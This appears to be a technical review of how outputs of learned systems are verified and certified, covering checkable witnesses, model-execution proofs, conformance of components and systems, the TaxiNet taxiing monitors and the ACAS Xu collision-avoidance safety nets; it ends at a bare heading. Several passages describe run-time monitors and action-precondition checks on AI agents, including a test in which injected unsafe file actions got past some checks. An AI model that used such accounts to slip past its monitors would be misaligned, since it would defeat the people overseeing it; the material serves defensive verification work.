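The factorization 7 × 13 is obvious evidence that 91 is composite. A claim that 97 is prime can also come with checkable evidence, though it is less obvious and relies on the prime factors of 96. Showing that a program is correct is harder, because no list of passed tests proves it. A formal proof would, if someone has a specification and can find the proof.

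Some witnesses can be enormous, such as proofs that a logical formula has no solution and the proofs that neural network verifiers produce. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) has the checker question two provers that can't communicate with each other, instead of reading the whole proof. On formulas with up to 250 variables, this made checking several orders of magnitude faster, but the provers needed about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver.

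Some of the best examples of learned systems with checkable outputs come from physics, where a checker can test a proposed solution against the equations. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) describes a checker that calculates an error bound for each approximate solution a network produces. The bounds were narrow for inputs like those in training and remained valid for other inputs, where a standard statistical method failed.

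There is no agreed checker for the verdict "this image shows no tumour". As with pedestrians, nobody has a formula over pixels that defines a tumour, so there is no postcondition ψ that a witness could prove. The classifier could support the verdict "tumour" by marking a suspicious region for a radiologist to examine, but to check "no tumour", the radiologist would have to examine the whole image again.

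One response is to treat the radiologist's judgement as correct by definition and try to use it sparingly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study proofs about computations that consult a person or a database. Earlier work had shown that no efficient method handles every such computation, because the result may depend on every answer, and the verifier would then have to check them all. Chen and colleagues show that a short check is possible if the result stays the same when a small share ε of the answers change. One of their methods needs on the order of 1/ε consultations.

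Suppose the radiologist would judge 1,000 small patches of an image. If 900 of them look normal, the verdict "most patches look normal" is robust, because a few changed judgements would not affect it. "No patch contains a tumour" isn't robust, since one changed judgement would reverse it, so the efficient method doesn't apply to the verdict that matters most to the patient.

### Explanations and confidence scores

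A classifier can explain its verdict without supplying a witness. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a language model's plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. They argue that users should instead ask whether the explanation's content can be checked in a way that has a known chance of exposing a false claim.

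If a hospital's classifier flags a prescription and gives the reason "the dose is 5,000 mg", a pharmacist can compare the dose with the limit. If the dose is over the limit, the flag is justified, even if the network reacted to something else. A reason such as "the prescribing pattern is unusual" gives the pharmacist nothing definite to check. An accurate description of the network's inner workings wouldn't justify the flag either, because the description can be accurate even when the network's answer is wrong.

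People also make mistakes when checking. Suppose someone applies Freivalds' check by hand and makes an error in at most 1% of rounds. A wrong product passes a round with probability at most 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51, so it passes five rounds with probability at most 0.51⁵, or about 3.5%. A correct product passes all five with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Adding rounds makes a wrong product less likely to pass but a correct one more likely to fail. Zhang and colleagues give general bounds of this kind, which hold even if the model adapts its answers to the questions.

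*Position* (2026), a paper on networks that solve puzzles and similar problems, cites a network that still failed on about 10.5% of puzzles after 4,096 attempts at each. If the puzzle is a Sudoku, the completed grid is its own witness, since anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes. The network's confidence score, however high, is not a witness and adds nothing to that check.

### Proof that the stated model ran

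A customer who sends a prescription to an online classifier might also want to know which model produced the verdict, as the supplier could quietly substitute a cheaper one. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a cryptographic proof for this purpose. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which is a short code that fixes the weights W. Each proof then establishes that

y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the customer's input, r is the random seed and F is an exact description of the model's arithmetic. For a language model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), one graphics processor produced the proof in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof was about 135 megabytes, and checking it took 19 seconds.

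F uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problems of ordinary networks but changes the model. The integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Repeated proofs would eventually reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, keeps the weights hidden.

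The proof establishes only that this model gave the verdict, not that the verdict was right, so it would still be valid if the model approved a fatal overdose. It could complement a verifier's proof about the same weights. The verifier's proof would show that the network flags every dose above 4,000 mg, and the supplier's proof would show that the supplier ran this network on this prescription. Both proofs would have to use the same arithmetic, and the network would have to be far smaller than the ones Solberg tested for current verifiers to handle it.

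### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour, however much computing power it has, and that AI systems should therefore attach a proof to each output. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints a string x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million random coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, since the program has to contain nearly all of them. The argument runs as follows:

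1. A single string of bits, x, encodes an input, the system's output and the policy that the output should satisfy. P(x) means that the output does satisfy the policy.
2. Compliant strings are common. For some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply. With d = 10, that is at least one string in 1,024.
3. Some compliant strings are therefore very complex. There are fewer than 2^(m−d) programs shorter than m − d bits, too few to print all the compliant strings of length m.
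4. The verifier is a formal theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one after another. It certifies x if a proof of P(x) exists in T.
5. For every sufficiently large n, T can't prove the statement "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x.
6. Therefore, no such verifier can certify every compliant string above a given complexity.

Step 5 is correct. Suppose T proved such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could search T's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the x in it. The program needs only a description of T and the search, perhaps 10,000 bits, plus a few dozen bits to specify n. So a program of little more than 10,000 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million. T would then have proved something false, which step 4 rules out.

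But step 6 doesn't follow. The contradiction comes entirely from the claim "K(x) > n", and Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that formal theories can't establish such claims for large n. A verifier only has to prove P(x), not that x is complex.

For a simple example of the gap, let P(x) mean that the first bit of x is 1. Half of all strings comply, so step 2 holds with d = 1, and compliant strings can be arbitrarily complex. Yet any theory that can describe strings proves P(x) for every compliant x, because the proof depends only on the first bit. Similarly, a prescription might arrive with a million bits of random noise from a scanner, but checking the hospital's dose rule still means comparing one number with 4,000.

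The conclusion does hold for some policies, for a different reason. Suppose the system outputs a program, and the policy requires that program to finish on every input. No sound theory whose proofs a computer can list can prove every true statement that a program meets this policy. This is because the policy is undecidable, and even a short program can be a case that a given theory can't prove or disprove.

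### One fixed network and a finite set of inputs

Even that obstacle disappears for a fixed network with finitely many inputs, if a program can check the policy. Checking the verdict on every input, as with the hospital's 20,001 possible doses, is then a proof. Complexity is also bounded here, because the shortest program that prints a string is never much longer than the string.

The remaining problem is the amount of computation. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, which is too many to test one by one.

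A theory can certify the same cases whether or not the system attaches a proof to each one. By Hasan's definition, a case already counts as certified if a proof exists, and if none exists, the system has nothing to attach. The practical benefit is that the system has to find the proof and the user only has to check it, which can take far less work than verifying the network for every input. To be sure of the greatest common divisor network on all pairs of numbers up to 10,000, someone would have to check 100 million answers. A user who needs one answer can check it with a few multiplications and, if the proof fails, run Euclid's algorithm instead.

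## Conformance of an interface and conformance of a whole system

The hospital wants its classifier to flag overdoses so that patients don't receive them. Patients' safety also depends on the pharmacy software, which may lose a correct flag, and on pharmacists, who may catch an overdose the classifier missed. Proofs, tests and witnesses for the classifier's verdicts are therefore only part of the evidence needed to judge whether patients are safe.

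A component's interface consists of the inputs and outputs it exchanges with the rest of a system. A contract pairs an assumption about the inputs with a guarantee about the outputs. For a pedestrian detector in a car, the assumption might be that it is daylight and the camera is clean, and the guarantee might be that the detector misses a visible pedestrian in at most 10% of frames. The detector has interface conformance if its outputs satisfy the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. System conformance means that the detector, the braking software, the car and its surroundings together satisfy a requirement such as "the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian".

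### Input-output conformance

Software testers have a standard definition of conformance at an interface, called input-output conformance or ioco. Gerhold and Stoelinga (2015), in *ioco theory for probabilistic automata*, state it in terms of traces, which are sequences of inputs and outputs. If σ is a trace, out(σ) is the set of outputs that can come next. An implementation i conforms to a specification s if:

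for every trace σ of s: outᵢ(σ) ⊆ outₛ(σ)

After any sequence that the specification covers, the implementation may produce only outputs the specification allows at that point. Silence counts as an output. If the only allowed output after a prescription for 5,000 mg is "flag", a classifier that returns nothing fails, just like one that returns "pass". At 3,500 mg, where the hospital's rules allow either verdict, a classifier that always flags still conforms, because it doesn't have to use every allowed output.

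The implementation must accept every input at any time, but the specification need not cover them all. Suppose the hospital's specification has no trace in which a doctor cancels a prescription during the check. If a doctor does so, the classifier's behaviour is unrestricted from then on, so it could pass the next ten overdoses and still conform.

Gerhold and Stoelinga extend the definition to systems that behave randomly. The system's probabilities must then also match the specified ones, which the tester checks by running the same test many times and comparing the observed frequencies with the specification. A detector that misses 5% of frames would fail a specification that sets the miss rate at exactly 10%, even though it is better, so the specification should allow a range of rates.

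### Neither kind of conformance implies the other

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car brakes if at least one of three consecutive frames shows a pedestrian. The car fails to brake only if the detector misses all three. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But consecutive frames look alike, and if the detector always misses either all three or none, the probability is 10%. The detector satisfies its contract in both cases because its per-frame miss rate is the same.

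Values in between are possible. If the detector has a 30% chance of missing the next frame after each miss, the car fails to brake for 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9% of pedestrians. With a 50% chance, it fails to brake for 2.5%. A requirement that the car brake for at least 99% of pedestrians would hold in the 30% case but not in the 50% case. To support such a requirement, the contract would have to limit how often the detector misses three frames in a row.

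The detector can also break its contract without changing how the car drives. If the contract requires the right label for every vehicle, labeling a truck as a car violates it, but braking software that treats both as obstacles will still stop in time.

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, found both harmless and potentially dangerous classification errors in a simulated emergency braking system. A network classified the camera images, and the car had to stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle ahead. The researchers generated images of another vehicle, varying its distance, its sideways position and the brightness. In one misclassified image the vehicle was too far away to matter, but in another it was close and slightly on the wrong side of the road, where the error could lead the car to violate the 2-metre requirement.

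There are too many possible camera images to try them all, so Dreossi and colleagues narrow the search by analysing the system twice without running the network. They first assume that the network classifies everything correctly. If the car still gets too close in some situation, the fault is not in the network. They then assume that the network classifies everything wrongly. If the car stays safe anyway, they treat the network's verdict as irrelevant in that situation. They search for dangerous misclassifications only in the remaining situations. This method assumes that an always-wrong network is at least as dangerous as one that is sometimes right, which may not be true of every system.

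### From error rates to system failures

If a classifier's errors follow a known pattern, an engineer can calculate how often the whole system will fail. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) does this from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each kind of object.

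In their example, a car drives along a road divided into 65 cells, with a sidewalk beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the sidewalk, and must not stop there otherwise. At every step, the classifier labels the sidewalk "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller treats the label as true. The label "object" makes the car slow to a crawl, and "empty" makes it speed up.

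When a pedestrian is present, the classifier returns "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15. Suppose the car starts at its top speed of 10 cells per step. It can change speed by only 1 at each step, so it has to slow down every time to stop by cell 56. Either "pedestrian" or "object" will do for the first nine steps, but the last step requires "pedestrian". The probability that the car stops in time is therefore:

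(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

With a classifier that is right two-thirds of the time, the car has about a 9% chance of stopping where it should. The paper gives this probability as 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the classifier instead gave a pedestrian the same label at every step, the car would stop with probability 10/15, or 67%. Correlation makes the car safer here because every step has to go well, whereas it made the car more dangerous in the three-frame example, where one good frame was enough.

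For other starting speeds, many sequences of labels can lead to a stop. Badithela and colleagues combine the confusion matrix with the controller to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker then adds the probabilities of all acceptable sequences.

The method also shows why one metric isn't enough to choose the best classifier. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the classifier recognises, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Developers of safety-critical systems often favour recall. In the example, a classifier with higher recall and lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when the sidewalk was empty, which breaks another requirement.

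### The assume-guarantee rule

Engineers would like to check a detector and the rest of a car separately and then combine the results. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use a standard rule for this. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ to mean that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The rule is:

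if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩

Here M₁ ‖ M₂ is the system in which both components run together, and "true" means that no assumption is needed. For the car, M₂ is the camera and detector, and M₁ is everything else. A could be "the detector recognises a pedestrian in at least one of any three consecutive frames", and P could be "the car brakes for every pedestrian who is in view for three frames".

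The premise ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ follows from the braking rule, provided the brakes work. The premise ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ is a claim about the detector, and a miss rate of 10% per frame doesn't establish it. Even if misses were independent, the detector would violate A for one pedestrian in a thousand.

The word "true" also prevents a circular argument. Suppose an aircraft stays near the centre of a taxiway as long as its camera system is accurate, and the camera system is accurate as long as the aircraft stays near the centre. The aircraft could still leave the taxiway even if both claims were correct, because neither establishes that either condition holds at the start or continues to hold. Engineers can sometimes repair the argument by showing that the aircraft starts near the centre and that each accurate estimate keeps it there until the next one.

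Conformance of the components implies conformance of the whole system only under further conditions, which Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Someone has to show that each component's assumptions hold where it runs. If a detector's contract assumes daylight, the contract guarantees nothing about the detector in a car driving at night.

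Data also has to keep its meaning as it moves between components. A controller that reads a distance of 30 feet as 30 metres will brake too late, even though 30 is a valid value in either unit. Mismatched timestamps or coordinate systems can cause similar faults. Software that converts the detector's output into another form, such as a map of nearby objects, has to preserve whatever later steps rely on. If it drops the detector's uncertainty, the planner may treat an uncertain detection as certain.

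When these conditions hold, engineers can update the detector without verifying the whole car again, as long as the new detector satisfies the same contract and its output keeps the same meaning.

### Deriving the assumption from the rest of the system

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate the assumption A from the controller and the aircraft, without examining the network. An engineer who guesses A instead may choose an assumption that is too weak to guarantee safety or stricter than the system needs.

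The example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35° away from it.

In the simplest model, the aircraft can be to the left, at the centre or to the right, and can point left, straight or right. That gives nine states and nine possible estimates. At each step, the controller reads the estimate and goes straight, turns left or turns right. The method works as follows:

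1. Check the model with perfect estimates. The aircraft never breaks either requirement, so the controller itself is sound.
2. Allow the estimates to take any value, however wrong, and find every sequence that can lead to a violation.
3. Trace each violation back to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbid that estimate at that point. The sequences that remain form the assumption.

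The researchers prove that this assumption is the weakest possible when it can refer to both the aircraft's true state and the estimates. A camera and network satisfy it exactly when the whole system is safe, so it allows every harmless error.

From this assumption they extract rules for individual images. For example, an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66° to the right has to turn left at once. The correct output is "right, pointing right", but the rule also allows the network to output "centre, pointing right" or "right, pointing straight". An accuracy test would count the last two as mistakes, but they produce the same left turn. Boeing engineers could use such rules as requirements for the network, since a network that satisfies all of them also satisfies the assumption.

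The deployed aircraft has the network's estimates of its position but not its true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derive another version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. This version has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. In a finer model with 303 possible estimates, the assumption has 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model. Calculating it took 82 seconds.

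Completing the assume-guarantee argument requires proving that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. The researchers consider this infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody has an exact mathematical model of the camera and the conditions around it. Instead, they use the assumption as a run-time monitor, a small program that follows the sequence of estimates and aborts the run when it reaches a forbidden one.

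The monitor can work without the true position because, in the model, the position follows exactly from the starting point and the commands. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface could take the aircraft off the predicted path, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images to find out how often the monitor would interrupt a run. In the resulting model, when the aircraft was to the left, the network reported "left" only 31.9% of the time and "centre" the rest of the time. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never broke either requirement. But the probability that the monitor would abort approached 100% as runs got longer. It did so more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network.

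An abort is safe only if something else can take control. Zheng and colleagues recommend an established design called Simplex, in which a monitor hands control from the learned system to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. For an aircraft on a taxiway, this controller might just apply the brakes.

### The same network in bright and dark conditions

If a network breaks its contract, an engineer can't tell from the contract alone how dangerous the system is. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) instead estimate TaxiNet's probability of failure. They divide Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network identifies the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

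They build a separate Markov chain for each condition, using a finer model with five positions and three headings. A scenario is 20 steps in one condition. The table gives the highest probability of leaving the safe range during two consecutive scenarios, for aircraft that have at least a 90% chance of starting in the stated position.

| Lighting | Start near the line, pointing straight | Start far to the right |
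|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The last row gives the result without the division, assuming that the lighting is drawn independently at each step, in proportion to the number of bright and dark images. For an aircraft that starts well, the pooled figure is ten times the bright one and little more than half the dark one. Real darkness lasts for many steps, so errors cluster, as they do when a detector sees three similar frames. The pooled figure would overstate the risk at an airport that allowed the system to operate only in bright conditions and understate it at one that used the system at night.

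Watson and colleagues also give a rule for longer runs whose lighting nobody can predict. Suppose that whenever a scenario starts in a condition φ, the probability of failure is at most ε, and if the aircraft doesn't fail, φ holds again at the end. Each scenario then establishes the assumption of the next one, so the probability of failure over k scenarios is at most:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright scenarios, a suitable φ has ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε is 0.306, which limits the risk over five scenarios to about 84%. The rule is safe but can greatly overestimate the risk.

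The system's surroundings matter in other ways too. The researchers applied the method to a simulated model racing car with a laser scanner. When the car started in the middle of the track, pointing straight, its worst-case failure probability was 6.9% over four right turns but 33.8% over four left turns. Someone might therefore accept the car for a clockwise circuit and reject it for an anticlockwise one.

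Watson and colleagues advise caution about the exact probabilities because the models are highly simplified. The models also assume that, within one lighting condition, the chance of each estimate depends only on the aircraft's current state. A worn stretch of centre line could cause several errors in a row even in bright light, and the 3.0% figure wouldn't account for that.

### Proofs about the structure around a judgement

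A monitor for TaxiNet can rely on a model of how the aircraft moves, but nobody has a comparable model for most of the questions people ask language models. However, a language model's output often enters ordinary software in a structured form, and a checker can prove properties of that structure.

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to read doctors' notes. It returns a record with a drug, a dose, a unit and a proposed action. A checker can establish:

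- the format: all four fields are present
- the types: the dose is a positive number and the unit is "mg"
- the permitted action: the system may hold or release a prescription but not change it, and it must hold any dose above 4,000 mg

If the model misreads 5,000 mg as 500 mg and proposes to release the prescription, the record passes every check. The proof that the software follows the dose rule is still valid, but it applies to the dose in the record, not the one the doctor wrote.

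*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) builds a general scheme around this division. Everything that depends on a learned judgement stays on one side of a "trust boundary". On the other side, the proof assistant Lean checks the calculations that use those judgements. Each certificate must list its unproved assumptions by name. Five of these concern things that neither mathematics nor cryptography can settle, such as whether a model has correctly judged that a document contradicts a claim. An auditor can ask for evidence about each one.

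One type of certificate covers answers that cite documents. Koomullil describes a medical recommendation in which 95% of the content has support, but the drug's label contradicts one claim, that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range. The recommendation would pass if it were scored only on support.

Koomullil's method splits an answer into separate claims and uses a model to judge how strongly each retrieved passage supports or contradicts each claim. A claim is contested if one passage strongly supports it and another strongly contradicts it. The software releases the answer only if the weight of supported claims is high enough and the weight of contradicted or contested claims is low enough. With 20 equally weighted claims and a limit of 2%, a single contradicted claim blocks the answer because it carries 5% of the total weight.

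Lean proves that the software never releases an answer above the limit, given the model's judgements. If the model fails to detect a contradiction, the software releases the answer and the certificate is still valid, so how well the method works has to be tested. On a public set of questions with planted contradictions, the method caught every contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch them all. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over several versions of the experiment before this result.

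### Permitted actions that are still unsafe

Another type of certificate covers actions by AI agents. Each action has a precondition and a postcondition. For deleting a file, the precondition might be that the file belongs to the user, is in a certain folder and is more than 30 days old. When the agent proposes an action, a small program allows it only if the precondition holds.

Koomullil tested this on file-organising tasks. The original plan was to trick the agent, which used GPT-5, with malicious instructions, but it refused more than 95% of them. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe proposals directly, which tests the checks without depending on the agent's judgement. The certificates blocked 12 of the 18 (67%), short of the target of at least 95% set in advance. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 5 (28%). None of the methods blocked any of six harmless proposals to change or delete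 files.

The program applied its rules correctly. Five of the six proposals that got through were deletions within a limit of five per task, and it blocked the sixth deletion. The other proposal that got through moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files didn't mention age. Every permitted action satisfied its precondition, so the interface conformed to its contract, but the contract allowed some actions that Koomullil had classed as unsafe. The program's log helped to identify the missing conditions, but someone had to recognise that those actions were unsafe before adding the conditions.

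### Valid parts in a contradictory package

Parts can also conform individually and contradict each other. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a release from DRSS, a system that uses AI agents to produce research reports. The underlying record supported a score of 60 points and a failed certificate, but the report in the same package gave 100 points and a "Gold Path". Every file had the right format and passed its own checks, but none of the checks compared the report with the certificate.

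Liu represents a release as a graph, in which the files are points and relations such as "supports" or "summarises" are the links between them. The release conforms if three conditions hold:

- every file satisfies its own contract
- every required relation between files holds
- the package is in a state that allows publication

In the DRSS case, a separate program would recalculate the result from the record and the scoring policy, get "fail, 60", and block the report. It could still release the record and the failed certificate as a smaller package. The program must not reuse the scoring code that produced the report, because an error in that code would affect both results.

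Two further rules prevent a good result in one place from hiding a failure elsewhere. First, a high overall score can't make up for a failed mandatory check. Liu reports another package that received a 100-point rating despite having no completed files and four known gaps. Second, approval applies only to what the approver examined, so approving one report doesn't approve the whole release.

If a release passes, Liu's guarantee is that it contains none of the faults on a declared list. This depends on four assumptions:

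1. The package's manifest, its list of contents, declares every file and relation that the checks need.
2. The checking program implements the checks correctly.
3. The cryptographic signatures and file fingerprints work as intended.
4. The published files are identical to the ones that the program checked.

The last assumption is easy to break. In one DRSS package, a report changed after the manifest had recorded its fingerprint. The guarantee also doesn't cover unlisted faults or a research method that was wrong from the start. If the record gave 60 points to a study that deserved 20, a release that reported 60 points everywhere would still pass.

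The evidence for the scheme is still limited. Liu derived the rules from three systems in the same research programme, and the DRSS failures show only that checking files one by one is not enough. Liu has not yet tested whether the full set of checks catches more faults than existing tools, or how many sound releases it would block.

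## Collision-avoidance networks and aviation certification

Some collision-avoidance networks have a complete specification, unlike a pedestrian detector. They are compressed copies of a large table, so an engineer can compare the network's verdict with the table's for every situation the table lists.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, part of a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing. About once a second, it takes measurements of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and returns one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" or "strong right", where "weak" means a gentle turn and "strong" means a sharp one.

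*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million situations, which differ in the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, and the time until they lose their vertical separation. For each situation, the table lists every advisory's expected cost, which engineers calculated from a model of how encounters develop. The system picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

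The tables are too big for most aircraft. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026), the system would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables. Pagetti (2023) reports that this reduced the memory needed from 4 GB to 3 MB.

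### Ten selected properties

Katz and colleagues first tried the Reluplex verifier on these networks. They checked ten properties rather than comparing the networks with the whole table. Each property, as *UR4NNV* (2024) explains, requires the outputs for a given region of inputs to stay within a safe set. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, give an example in plain words: if the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone, the system should not raise an alert.

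A proof of such a property covers every input in its region, including those between the table's entries. But a network can satisfy the property about distant intruders and still advise turning the wrong way when an intruder is close. In 47 of the verification competition's 186 collision-avoidance checks, the network violates the property.

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the table directly. Where the table gives "clear of conflict", the networks agreed with it on 92% to 99% of entries. Where the table requires a turn, they agreed on only 57% to 70%. (Any difference counts as a disagreement, so some of these errors may be as mild as "weak left" instead of "strong left".)

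Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. One of the networks agreed with the table on 97.76% of the "clear of conflict" entries and 57.44% of the entries advising a turn. If 95% of all entries were "clear of conflict", its overall accuracy would be 0.95 × 97.76% + 0.05 × 57.44%, or 95.7%, even though it gets more than two in five of the turns wrong.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Because the table is finite, engineers can find and correct all of these mistakes. They run the network on every entry and, wherever it disagrees with the table, store the situation and the table's advisory. In flight, the program checks this store first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. Christensen and colleagues call the combination of network and store a safety net.

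Suppose an intruder is 11,000 feet away and flying in the opposite direction. The table and the network both give "clear of conflict", so the engineers store no entry for this situation. In flight, the program finds no entry, runs the network and returns "clear of conflict".

Suppose an intruder is 3,000 feet straight ahead. The table gives "strong left", but the network gives "weak left", so the engineers store this situation with the table's advisory. In flight, the program finds the entry and returns "strong left" without running the network.

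The result is correct for every entry in the table, however inaccurate the network is, so the network's accuracy affects only how much memory the system needs. For example, a network that always returned "clear of conflict" would still work, but the store would have to contain every situation that requires a turn.

Engineers train and test the network on the whole table, despite the usual rule against testing on training data. They can do this because the table contains every input the network will receive, provided the program rounds live measurements to the nearest entry. They also have to repeat the test on the software and hardware that will fly, since rounding may differ there.

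### How much memory does a safety net save?

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems. One gives the five turning advisories, and the other gives nine advisories about climbing and descending.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
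| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than 4 GiB, and the vertical one is about 18 times smaller. Speed isn't a problem, since each advisory took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation.

The comparison overstates how much space the safety nets save, though, because the 4 GiB figure is for a much larger system. The horizontal table here has only 40 × 53,792 = 2,151,680 entries. Each advisory fits in one byte, so a list of the correct advisories in a fixed order would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For the vertical system, the list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net. Neither the list nor the safety net includes the costs of the advisories.

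Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact store would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, close to the size of the plain list if each byte held two advisories. The real advantage would have to come from larger tables. Both aircraft in the horizontal system always fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the official standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. A table for the full range of conditions would need roughly 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 in the simplified one. The researchers expect a safety net for the full table to be considerably larger, but they haven't built one.

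Boniol and colleagues compress the full table without a network. They write each situation as 30 binary digits and build a decision diagram, which reaches an advisory by testing one digit at a time. Neighbouring situations often have the same advisory, so many branches are identical, and the diagram stores identical branches only once. For one of the five tables, the diagram covers nearly 90 million situations with 483,638 decision points. It reproduces every advisory exactly, so there are no mistakes to store. A learned classifier may therefore be unnecessary when the specification is a complete table.

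### Grid points and boxes

The table's entries form a grid. The simplified horizontal system, for example, has entries for intruders at 3,000 and 4,000 feet but none in between. Comparing the network with the table at the grid points therefore doesn't show what the network would do for an intruder at 3,450 feet.

An earlier study checked the space in between. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues divided the space into boxes with table entries at their corners. For each box B, they tried to prove that

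advisories the network can give in B ⊆ advisories the table gives at the corners of B

If they couldn't prove this, they stored the box, and the program used the table's values there instead of the network's output. They fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only intruders at the same height, which left 304,000 boxes. Covering all speeds would have required about 37 billion. A fast bounding tool settled most boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower solvers, including Reluplex, then spent at least 48 hours on the rest. The two best network designs agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of entries before correction.

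Suppose the table gives "strong left" at both 3,000 and 4,000 feet. The network gives the same advisory at both points but switches to "clear of conflict" between 3,400 and 3,600 feet. Comparing the two only at the grid points would miss the switch. The box fails the check because "clear of conflict" isn't among the advisories at its corners, so the program won't use the network anywhere in that box.

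The box check is less strict where the corners disagree. If the table gives "strong left" at one corner and "weak left" at another, the network may give either one anywhere in the box. About 87% of the boxes had a single correct advisory.

Christensen and colleagues avoid the gap in a different way. Their program rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before running the network, so it treats an intruder at 3,450 feet as if it were at 3,000 feet and returns "strong left". The network never receives an input between grid points, so its behaviour there doesn't matter. The guarantee would no longer hold without the rounding step.

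The rounded advisory may still differ from what the original system would give. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original systems interpolate, meaning that they estimate costs between grid points from the costs at the neighbouring points. Suppose the table contains these costs:

| Advisory | Cost at 3,000 feet | Cost at 4,000 feet | Interpolated cost at 3,400 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 10 | 20 | 14 |
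| Weak left | 12 | 10 | 11.2 |

For an intruder at 3,400 feet, the lowest interpolated cost belongs to "weak left". A system that rounds to 3,000 feet chooses "strong left". Both systems agree with the table at every grid point, yet they give different advisories here. (Boniol and colleagues describe the original system as using the nearest grid point, in which case there would be no such difference.)

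The points at the far end of the simplified horizontal grid are 8,000 feet apart, so rounding may also make the program treat an intruder as almost 4,000 feet nearer or farther than it is.

### Agreement with the table doesn't prevent collisions

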